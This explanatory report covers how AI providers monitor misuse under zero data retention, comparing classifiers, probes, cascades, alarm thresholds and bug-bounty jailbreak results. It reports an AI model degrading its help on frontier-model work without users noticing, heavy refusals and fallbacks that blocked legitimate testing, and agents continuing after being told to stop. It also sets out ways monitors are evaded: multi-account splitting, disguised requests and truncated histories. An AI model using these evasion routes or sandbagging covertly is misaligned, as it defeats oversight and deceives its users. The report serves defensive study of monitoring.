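# Safety monitoring of AI systems without data retention: real-time classifiers and privacy-preserving usage analysis

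## What zero data retention removes from a provider's view

Companies that run large language models for others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, monitor customers' prompts and the models' outputs for misuse, such as writing malware, and for malfunction, such as an AI agent doing things nobody asked for. Many business customers do not want a provider to keep this text because it contains patient records, financial data or unpublished research. Providers offer these customers zero data retention (ZDR), which means they do not store prompts and outputs after returning the response, apart from stated exceptions.

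Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider can still run other programs on a prompt while the model processes it. However, the provider cannot return to the text a week later or compare it with other requests to see whether they are related.

### The path of a request

Suppose a hospital's software sends a discharge letter to a model to be summarized in plain language. The request goes through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The provider's server decrypts the request and checks which customer's key came with it. An inline classifier, a model that assesses prompts or outputs while the provider is serving the request, then checks the prompt and can block, reroute or flag the request. The language model writes the summary, which a classifier may also check before it goes back to the hospital. Microsoft filters both prompts and outputs this way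 in Foundry, its cloud service that hosts OpenAI's models among others, and neither the filter nor the language model stores the text it processes.

None of the steps so far requires writing to disk, but a request can still leave traces. To save computation, providers cache the numbers a model computes while reading a prompt, called key/value tensors, and reuse them when another request has the same opening. OpenAI keeps these tensors encrypted on the machine that holds the graphics processor. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a cache held in memory, together with cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text. The tensors and hashes are derived from the prompt but are not readable text.

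Application state is OpenAI's term for the data a feature has to store to work. If the hospital uploads a file for later use, runs a batch of letters overnight or lets the provider keep a conversation's history, the provider has to store text for the customer's convenience.

The abuse-monitoring log, by contrast, serves the provider. At OpenAI it can contain prompts and responses, plus metadata derived from them, such as classifier outputs. A provider can also keep only the derived metadata, leaving a record of the suspected harm's category and severity, the time and the account, without the flagged text. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even for ZDR customers, to enforce its usage policy.

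How long each trace lasts depends on the contract. The table below gives the terms for API customers. The terms for flagged text come from Anthropic's support article for commercial customers, *How long do you store my organization's data?*

| Trace | Default terms | Under ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Text for abuse monitoring | OpenAI: up to 30 days. Anthropic: up to 30 days, or up to 2 years after a flag | OpenAI: none, apart from certain images. Anthropic: none, or up to 2 years after a flag |
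| Application state | OpenAI: 30 days for stored responses, until deletion for conversations. Anthropic: 29 days for batches | No text on eligible endpoints, apart from short exceptions such as 1 hour for audio at OpenAI. Default terms on ineligible ones |
| Caches | OpenAI: up to 24 hours. Anthropic: a lifetime that the customer selects | Same |
| Verdict records | Anthropic: scores for up to 7 years after a flag | Anthropic: still kept |

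Both companies reserve the right to keep text longer if the law requires it or they need it to deal with abuse. Anthropic also describes its default retention in two ways. According to its support article, it deletes API text within 30 days. According to its developer documentation, it keeps no conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, yet the same documentation gives "standard data retention" as 30 days. Customers for whom the difference matters should go by the contract.

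### ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring

OpenAI offers approved customers two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the customer's prompts and responses out of the abuse-monitoring logs, with a rare exception for images and files, and leaves every feature of the platform available. ZDR does the same to the logs, but also forces the setting that stores responses to "false" on the two main text endpoints (API addresses that each accept a particular kind of request), even if the customer's software asks for storage. Abuse investigators therefore lose about the same information under either exemption, and the difference is in what the customer's own features may store.

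Both exemptions apply to "customer content". OpenAI classes its classifiers' outputs as metadata, so on a plain reading it may still keep those outputs when it discards the text. A customer with either exemption also becomes responsible for making sure that its own users follow OpenAI's policies.

Microsoft also uses the name "modified abuse monitoring" for its exemption from the normal procedure. Normally, algorithms look for signs of recurring abuse. When they find some, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review by an AI model and, if necessary, by authorised employees. For an exempted customer, Microsoft stores no sample and no employee reads anything, though automated review may continue as requests come in. If that review suggests severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Microsoft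 warns that without human review the detection of potential abuse "may be less accurate", but does not say by how much.

### What "zero" leaves out

US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, as OpenAI notes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The company scans images and files when customers submit them. If its classifier detects possible abuse, it keeps the image for manual review, regardless of the customer's retention settings.

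The two companies treat text differently under ZDR. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for ZDR customers, so a false alarm can put a confidential document into storage for that long. OpenAI promises ZDR customers that its staff cannot review their content, apart from the image exception, so its reviewers have no text to read even when an alarm is correct. Under a provision it calls Safety Retention, however, OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models after written notice, if it reasonably needs to do so to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag.

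Some features cannot work without storage. OpenAI's ineligible endpoints include those for files, batches, fine-tuning, stored conversations and hosted agents. Anthropic's similar list includes files, batches, code execution, the connector to outside tools, and Managed Agents, whose transcripts persist until the customer deletes them. Anthropic lets ZDR customers call these features but treats each call as a choice to exclude that data from the arrangement. An engineer at the hospital who adds one file upload therefore changes what the provider keeps, without seeing an error message. Organisations that have enabled Anthropic's separate arrangement for health data do get an error for most such calls. Text that a model sends to a third party, for instance in a web search, is subject to the third party's policy.

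Where an agent runs matters for monitoring it. An agent that runs on the provider's infrastructure leaves a stored transcript, but the provider has none if the customer runs the same agent on its own machines through the ordinary message endpoint under ZDR.

ZDR does not cover consumer plans. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets separate terms for Claude Free, Pro and Max, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR never applied to the Free, Plus, Go and Pro tiers of ChatGPT. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also excluded its most capable models from ZDR, with some exceptions. Its *Covered Models* page attributes this policy to the need for safeguards that examine more than one request at a time. Providers therefore still have a good deal of text they can use to learn what misuse looks like. What they learn may not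 apply well to ZDR traffic, because a business pipeline's ten thousand automated requests a night do not look much like one person's chats on a phone.

### What a provider does with stored text

Human review is the most familiar use of retained data. A classifier given a script that scans a network for open ports cannot easily distinguish a company's own security tester from an intruder, because both might send the same prompt. A reviewer who can read the surrounding conversation can often tell them apart, because the tester has mentioned the scope of the engagement or the intruder has asked how to avoid notice. Microsoft's reviewers retrieve individual requests by their identifiers, and only after the monitoring system has flagged the data or found it to be part of a potentially abusive pattern.

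Stored text also lets a provider link events. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. In a best-of-N attack, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. Each variation may look like a clumsy question on its own, but the attack is plain when they are read together. A verdict record can help link these attempts by showing an unusual number of flags on one account, but it can only link the attempts that the classifier flagged.

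The ability to search past traffic is the hardest loss to make up for. Suppose that on 20 March a researcher discovers a new phrasing that defeats a model's safeguards. A provider with 30 days of text can search it for everyone who used the phrasing and read the model's responses. A provider with only verdict records can search only for what the old classifier recognised, which does not include the new phrasing. Anthropic's exception for flagged sessions does not help, because it preserves only text that the classifier caught. Under ZDR, the provider can update its classifier and catch the phrasing from 21 March onwards, but it cannot learn about earlier uses unless the customer has kept its own logs and chooses to share them.

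A fourth use is training better classifiers, which improve when developers can train them on real mistakes, both the harmless prompts they flagged and the harmful ones they missed. For business traffic, contracts already limited this use before ZDR applied. OpenAI does not train its models on API data unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic promises not to use retained data for model training without express permission. Neither promise specifies whether a safety classifier counts as a "model". A classifier developer would want to settle this before relying on stored prompts as training data, and under ZDR most of those prompts will not exist.

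### Recall, false positives and the base rate

Judging any of these monitors requires three quantities. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

In a hypothetical example, a provider receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01 percent. A classifier with 90 percent recall flags 90 of the harmful requests and misses 10. If its false positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about one in 112 of the 10,089 flags is correct, although both error rates seem acceptable.

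If the provider stores flagged text, reviewers can check all the flags or a sample of them to find the real cases. Otherwise, it has 10,089 entries that share a category label and may be hard to tell apart. A provider that stores unflagged text can also look for the ten missed cases by sampling that traffic at random, though this is slow at this base rate. If it discards unflagged text, it has nothing to sample and cannot measure its recall on that traffic after the fact.

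All three quantities depend on what counts as one case. Someone who plans a break-in with 300 innocuous-looking questions may add nothing to the harmful total when requests are counted, but adds one case when accounts are counted. A monitor can therefore have excellent recall for requests and miss that person completely.

### Harms by how much traffic reveals them

In August 2026, OpenAI said that its safety systems for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction on its own. Such checks are stateless, meaning that each one uses a single request and no information from earlier ones. Cross-session monitoring examines several sessions or accounts together. Whether a provider needs it depends on the harm, and it is useful to sort harms by the least traffic someone would need to see to recognise them.

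| Span of traffic | Example | What a stateless check sees |
|---|---|---|
| One message | A user asks for instructions to make a nerve agent | The whole case |
| One conversation or agent run | An agent goes on deleting files after the user has told it to stop | The case, if the request carries the earlier turns |
| Several sessions of one account | A user sends hundreds of variants of a forbidden request until one works | Separate attempts, some of which it may flag |
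| Many accounts | A group divides its study of one target's network among twenty accounts | Ordinary technical questions |
| A whole population | After an update, a model gives one user in 50,000 a wrong drug dose | Single answers that look plausible |

The examples in the middle rows are based on ones the companies give. OpenAI lists repeated probing of safeguards, coordination across accounts, threats disguised as routine research, and an agent that continues after being told to stop. Anthropic adds state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. Both companies use these cases to justify new monitoring schemes, but neither reports how much misuse is invisible in single requests. It is credible on its face that such misuse exists, but outsiders don't know what share of all misuse it makes up. A customer would need to know that share to weigh the risk against the privacy of its records.

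The second row is more favourable to ZDR than it first appears. If the provider stores no conversation, the customer's software has to resend the earlier turns with each new request to give the model context. A classifier that reads the request can therefore read the conversation so far, even though it retains nothing. This is less reliable in long agent runs, where the software may save space by dropping old tool results or replacing earlier turns with a summary. Anthropic offers ZDR-eligible functions for both. If these edits have removed an order to stop from the history the classifier reads, the agent's next action may look normal.

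An "account" in the third row is often a company that serves thousands of people through a single key, and the provider receives their requests as one stream. An odd pattern in that stream could come from one determined attacker or from many unconnected users. Anthropic lets customers register profiles of their end users. These profiles contain no prompts or outputs, but ZDR doesn't cover the feature, and Anthropic stores the profile data until the customer deletes it.

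A provider can't detect the problem in the last row by watching individual users, however closely. One wrong dose looks like an isolated error, and the provider has to compare many conversations to see that the errors began with the update. Some tools, such as Anthropic's Clio, work at this level by summarising groups of conversations.

A harm can move from one row to another. Someone whose direct question is refused can split it into parts and ask them in separate sessions, and someone who fears a limit on one account can open another. Stateless checks therefore tend to catch careless users more reliably than patient ones. These workarounds take effort, since the attacker has to assemble the pieces and each new account may need a payment method. ZDR is also harder to get than an ordinary account because OpenAI and Anthropic both approve customers for it individually, which probably lowers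 the base rate of misuse among them. But the approval covers only the company that signs the contract, not everyone who uses its product or a thief who steals its key.

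## Screening each request as it passes

An inline classifier needs no stored text, so under ZDR it is one of the provider's two main defences against misuse, along with the main model's training to refuse. How much the classifier catches depends on which parts of the exchange it reads and how large a classifier the provider can afford to run on all its traffic.

### From prompt to verdict

The simplest design uses two classifiers, each a small language model trained only for this task. The first reads the prompt. If the prompt passes, the main model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the second classifier reads the answer as it grows. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first published system, which uses this design. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a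 written set of rules about what to allow and block, so the training did not depend on customers' prompts.

Checking the answer catches cases where an innocent-looking prompt leads to a dangerous answer. The provider can stop the answer midway, but the user may already have received the beginning. Holding back each batch of tokens until the classifier has checked it prevents this, but makes the user wait a little longer.

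Checking the prompt and the answer separately leaves a gap. An attacker can scatter a forbidden request through harmless text, then have the model answer in terms that look innocent without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found both weaknesses in the older design and replaced it with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then each new batch of the answer together with the prompt.

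Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two such attacks, and its score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. Someone who gets past the classifier may therefore get a much less capable model. The gap between the two scores suggests that a better disguise might reduce the model's performance less.

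### Probes and cascades

Running a second language model on every request is expensive. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the main model. The exchange classifier cost 50 percent more than the older design because it used a larger model to read the answers.

A cascade reduces computation by using a lightweight check to screen everything and passing only suspicious cases to a better one. Because the first check never refuses anything itself, the provider can set it to react to weak signs of trouble. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, only about 10 percent of traffic reached the second classifier. The first classifier was a third of the size of the second but still accounted for 77 percent of the computation because it read everything.

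They then replaced this first classifier with a probe. As a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b, and p = σ(z)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned from examples, and σ converts the raw score *z* into a probability of harm, *p*, between 0 and 1. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only the calculation of *p*. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

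The score for a single token is noisy, and one odd word could stop a harmless answer. The system therefore uses a running average:

s(t) = α · z(t) + (1 − α) · s(t − 1)

where α sets how much weight the newest token gets. The probe has to carry only one number, *s*, from each token to the next, and the provider can discard it when the request ends.

Training the probe is harder than running it, because the labels apply to whole exchanges while the probe has to score unfinished ones. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards giving the shared paragraph a 50 percent chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could score the opening as harmless and raise the score when the answer turned harmful. They also averaged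 scores over 16 tokens during training. Each change made the probe harder to get past, and using both worked best.

When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination was more robust than either alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

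*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly different cascade, which Google DeepMind uses. Its probe has two thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lower one passes, a prompt that scores above the upper one is flagged, and only prompts in between go to a language model for a slower check.

### What the provider does after an alarm

The bluntest response to a flagged request is to refuse it or cut off the answer. Anthropic took a softer approach in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos-class model. It sent certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic now sends biology requests to the newer Opus 5. A researcher who triggers a false alarm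 can still get an answer, though from a weaker model. Rerouting is only as safe as that weaker model, which has its own classifiers and may also refuse.

Anthropic also planned for Fable 5 to respond to requests about developing frontier language models by altering the prompt or the model's internal computation, making its help less effective without users noticing. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback, and Willison reported that the API would also return a reason for each refusal. A visible refusal gives an attacker some idea of where the boundary is, but a hospital whose software suddenly performs worse needs to know whether a safeguard or a fault is the cause.

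A provider can also let the request through and only record a flag. In a shadow deployment, the provider does this to test a new classifier on live traffic before using it to block requests.

### Test results for weapons-related requests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues ran the 2025 version on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, and found that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals.

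For the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards to people who could break through the safeguards. Participants looked for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight weapons-related questions. The researchers counted a method as a serious breach if, by their scoring, its answers to more than five of the questions were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table compares the four designs they tested.

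| Design | Serious breaches | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

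The drop in compute is the clearest result. If the 100 in the first row corresponds to roughly the 24 percent overhead of the 2025 system, the final design adds less than 1 percent to the compute needed to run the main model. This conversion is rough because the systems guarded different models.

The evidence for better protection is weaker because there were few breaches. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four. Finding only one is encouraging, but on a simple calculation, chance alone would give a result that low about one time in nine. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between rounds. No participant found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. Experts outside the reward programme found such methods against the two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and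 considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but much of the difference comes from where the threshold was set. Their own version of the older design, with a different threshold, refused only 0.073 percent. They measured the 0.05 percent during a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of that traffic, and the system would have refused fewer than 1 percent of the escalated cases. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can hardly be much above 0.05 percent.

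These figures don't measure recall on real misuse. The closest equivalent comes from about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers tried to extract weapons information. The best probe let through about 1.4 percent of the attacks when the researchers set it to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, which matters to a provider whose customers include laboratories.

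### Test results for hacking-related requests

Hacking requests are harder to classify because defenders ask for many of the same things as attackers. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not on its answers. The table gives the error rates of three of their classifiers on each kind of prompt, as percentages. The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt. The selected probe is the one they chose for further experiments. The last column shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to act as a classifier.

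| Kind of prompt | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless (false alarms)** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations over several turns | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Harmful (misses)** | | | |
| Short attack requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
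| Attack requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that escalate towards an attack | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests an AI model rewrote to hide their purpose | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages scores over the whole prompt, so it missed nearly every attack inside a very long one. The long harmless prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and a few dangerous sentences barely change the mean of so many scores. The selected probe instead computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. This largely solved the problem, even though the researchers had trained the probe only on short prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

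The miss rates partly reflect how Kramár and colleagues set the threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A provider that cared more about misses could lower the threshold, but it would wrongly flag more programmers' requests. Even with this weighting, the selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding requests, about fourteen times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's weapons system would have refused. The test sets differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much harder it is to screen for hacking than for weapons.

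Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. Google has put probes based on this work into live versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and the last row of the table is consistent with that.

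Anthropic chose to accept many more false alarms with Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. The classifiers are meant to stop malware development and data theft, and also work such as penetration testing (testing a system's security by trying to break in), which is legitimate when the system's owner has agreed to it. Anthropic acknowledges that the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

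Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive hacking task in tests that did not try to evade them, SC Media reported. An outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques and found that the model complied with no harmful single-message requests, according to The Hacker News (2026). ITPro reported that a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. An automated attacker succeeded 5.4 percent of the time in a tougher internal test, which let it continue for 400 turns and backtrack whenever the safeguards blocked it.

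False alarms disrupted outside testing of Fable 5. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 percent.

Researchers at Amazon soon bypassed Fable 5's hacking safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic says that less capable models could do the same, so the technique gave attackers little new. By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also raised more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

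Later changes made the safeguards intervene less often. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the hacking safeguards with the September release of Fable 5.1. Part of that reduction came from allowing searches for software vulnerabilities, so it does not measure accuracy alone. These announcements give only relative changes in false alarms, so a customer cannot work out how often its own harmless requests will trigger the safeguards. They also do not state how much computation the safeguards use.

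### What a resent history lets a classifier read

Under zero data retention, the customer's software normally resends the earlier turns with each new message, so an exchange classifier can evaluate that message in the context of the whole chat. If the classifier reprocessed the full history every time, it would process 55 turns over a ten-turn chat. Caching the computation for the earlier turns avoids most of that extra work.

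Users of Fable 5 can see this happen. After a fallback, they can switch the conversation back from Opus to Fable, but Anthropic warns that the same safeguards may intervene again if the original request is still in the conversation. It notes that editing the message often helps. So the check covers old turns as well as new ones, but only in the form the user's side sends them.

A classifier can miss misuse even when it sees the whole conversation. The selected Gemini probe missed 8.6 percent of short attack requests but 26.3 percent of conversations that became malicious over several turns. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier cut those misses by about half, but it wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of the harmless security conversations. Gradual misuse therefore goes undetected partly because of classifier errors, which a provider can work on reducing without storing any data.

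Other failures come from missing text. The classifier cannot read text that an agent's software has cut or summarised, and a new session or a second account starts with an empty history. A user who goes back to a point before a refusal also removes the blocked attempt from the history.

A customer's software can also alter the history. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier conversation while keeping the transcript of the model's prior thinking. Anthropic did this to prevent competitors from extracting that thinking, and the rule does not apply to users who give up the transcript. In principle, a provider could protect more of the history without storing it by cryptographically signing each answer and checking the signature when the answer comes back. This would show whether an answer had been changed, but not whether the user had left out an exchange.

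### What the provider can't do once the text is gone

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider cannot run a new classifier on past traffic. Anthropic required 30 days of retention for Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. When it announced the classifier for the Amazon technique on 30 June, it still had text from launch day and could search it for earlier uses of the technique. A new probe also needs stored text, because the provider has to run the old prompts through the model again to recompute the activations.

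Stored text also helps when a classifier fails to run. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses two such cases from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In one, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with a powerful model, and Anthropic reviewed the logs to confirm that the risk was low. In the other, an "internal use" label on a contractor's traffic switched off the biology classifiers for almost a year, across about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people. A classifier's measured recall does not apply to traffic that never reaches it. If the same mistake affected ZDR traffic, the provider could fix it but could not find out what the classifiers had missed.

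The lack of retained data hampers classifier training less than one might expect. Anthropic trains its classifiers largely on synthetic examples. For the biology update, it describes rewriting the rules, consulting experts and producing new training data, none of which necessarily requires a customer's prompt. Even so, SecurityBrief Asia reported that when Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for Mythos-class models, it gave reducing false positives as one of the purposes. Synthetic examples can leave out cases such as a nurse's unusual question about a toxin, which a classifier might wrongly flag.

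Providers can fill some of this gap with traffic they are allowed to keep. Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on stored consumer conversations, and Kramár and colleagues used requests from Google products after removing personal information. Such substitutes can mislead when ZDR traffic differs from them, as the Gemini results illustrate. The simple probe missed 13.7 percent of short attack requests but 99.1 percent of those in very long prompts, so testing only short requests might have made it look acceptable. A provider that tunes its classifier on short consumer chats could similarly miss attacks in a customer's long documents. A shadow deployment on the ZDR traffic would show an unusual number of alarms, but not the attacks that the classifier failed to flag.

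## Setting alarm thresholds and measuring errors without stored traffic

A classifier gives each request a score, and the provider chooses the threshold score at which to act. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how rare the harm is and what the provider does after an alarm.

### One harmful request in a million

Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier with 90 percent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent flags 90 of the harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct.

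A second classifier can re-examine the flagged requests. With 90 percent recall and a false positive rate of 1 percent, it keeps 81 of the 90 real cases and about 1,000 of the false alarms. One alarm in 13 is then correct, but the two stages together catch only 81 percent of all real cases.

This assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent, so a harmless request that sets off the first is no more likely than any other to set off the second. But a toxicologist's question about lethal doses may well set off both. If the first classifier mostly passes on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14 percent of the time, a second stage with that error rate would leave 14,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

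For two classifiers with false positive rates f₁ and f₂, the share of harmless requests that both flag is:

f₁f₂ + φ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

Here φ is the correlation between their false alarms, which is zero when the errors are independent. The same formula works for harmful requests if recall replaces the false positive rate. The table uses the same φ for both kinds of request.

| Correlation φ | False alarms per day | Harmful requests caught | Correct alarms |
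|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 81 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.01 | 4,100 | 81 | 1 in 52 |
| 0.05 | 16,700 | 81 | 1 in 206 |
| 0.1 | 32,400 | 82 | 1 in 397 |

Even a tiny correlation between the two classifiers matters, because independent false alarms would coincide only once in 100,000 harmless requests. The correlation hardly improves detection of harmful requests, since both classifiers already flag most of them.

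A provider can measure this effect without keeping any text. Nearly all first-stage alarms are false, so the share that the second stage also flags is close to the second stage's false positive rate on the requests it receives. The calculation should use this rate, because a rate measured on ordinary traffic will usually be too low.

These counts do not show how many real cases the second stage discards. Anthropic tested this on its monitors for staff use of AI agents. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms.

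### Blocking, flagging and banning

A rule from decision theory sets a threshold for each response. Let F be the loss from acting against a harmless request and M the loss from failing to act against a harmful one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability that a request is harmful exceeds F / (F + M).

For blocking, F is often small because the user can rephrase the request or use another model. If one alarm in 1,100 is correct, blocking is justified when a miss does more than about 1,100 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That ratio is easy to accept for nerve agent instructions but hard to accept for a port scanner that anyone can download. The alarms nearest the threshold are less likely to be correct than the average alarm, so a careful provider would check whether blocking is still justified for those.

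Human review of flagged text takes staff time. At five minutes per alarm, the first classifier alone would occupy about 1,000 full-time reviewers, and the two independent stages together about 11. Flagging also reduces privacy if the provider stores the text. If a provider had 1,000 false alarms a day and kept all flagged text for the two years that Anthropic's terms allow, it would eventually hold about 730,000 harmless requests.

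A search of stored text can start with a looser threshold because no user is waiting for an answer. When Anthropic looked for evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, it scanned 481 million transcripts and selected 9.2 million, about 2 percent, for closer review (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Blocking 2 percent of live requests would be much more disruptive. Under ZDR, the provider has to do all its screening while the text is still in memory.

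Banning a customer needs the strongest evidence because it can cut off a whole company. A customer that sends 10,000 harmless requests a day would set off about ten false alarms a day at the first classifier's error rate, so a ban after one alarm would soon remove almost every large customer. Requiring 20 alarms in a day would still ban this customer wrongly about once every 290 days, even if its false alarms were independent. They usually aren't, because a customer such as a toxicology laboratory asks the same kind of question all day. A count of alarms can therefore justify contacting a customer, but it is weak evidence for a ban.

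The threshold can also vary by user. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a Cyber Verification Program that offers qualifying security professionals "reduced blocking classifiers." These users make legitimate requests that resemble attacks, which raises the false positive rate, and vetting should lower the base rate of misuse. Both changes make an alarm less likely to be correct. The risk is that someone who steals a verified account also gets the looser threshold.

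### Testing with requests whose answer is known

When harm is rare, alarm counts give a good estimate of the overall false positive rate, but they are almost useless for estimating recall. If all 100 harmful requests in the example disappeared, the first classifier's daily alarms would fall from about 100,090 to 100,000, a smaller change than the day-to-day chance variation of about 300. To estimate recall, the provider needs requests it already knows are harmful.

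The provider can plant misuse requests in live traffic from a test account and check whether the classifier catches them. If it catches all 300 planted requests, the provider can be 95 percent confident that the classifier misses fewer than 1 percent of requests like those. Testers plant the kinds of misuse they have thought of, so the test will overstate the catch rate if real misuse is stranger. Requests from a test account may also take a different route through the system from a customer's requests.

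Red-team sets, which are attacks written by people trying to get past the safeguards, contain more inventive requests. They may understate recall on ordinary misuse, because most users make less effort to hide their purpose. They can also overstate recall on future attacks, particularly if the developers have already trained the classifier on the same set. The measured recall also depends on who writes the attacks. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that the UK's AI Security Institute finds new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other channels do. A provider that relied only on those other channels would have overestimated its classifier.

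Synthetic traffic is cheaper because a language model can write both harmful and harmless requests, with labels that follow from its instructions. It can also write enough of them for precise estimates. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1 percent to within a tenth of its value takes about 400,000 harmless requests. But a classifier trained on synthetic examples may recognise the generator's style, which inflates its recall in the test. Synthetic harmless requests also tend to be less odd than real ones, which makes the false positive rate look too low. Adding more examples from the same generator narrows the error bars but doesn't correct either bias.

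### Learning from real customers

A silent trial run, or shadow deployment, tests a new classifier on real requests instead of invented ones. The provider can run it alongside the old classifier and count the requests that only one of them flags. These counts show how disruptive the new classifier would be, but not which classifier is right when they disagree. They also miss how users would respond to the new classifier's refusals. People who rephrase a blocked request three times may set off three more alarms, so the live system could produce more alarms than the trial did.

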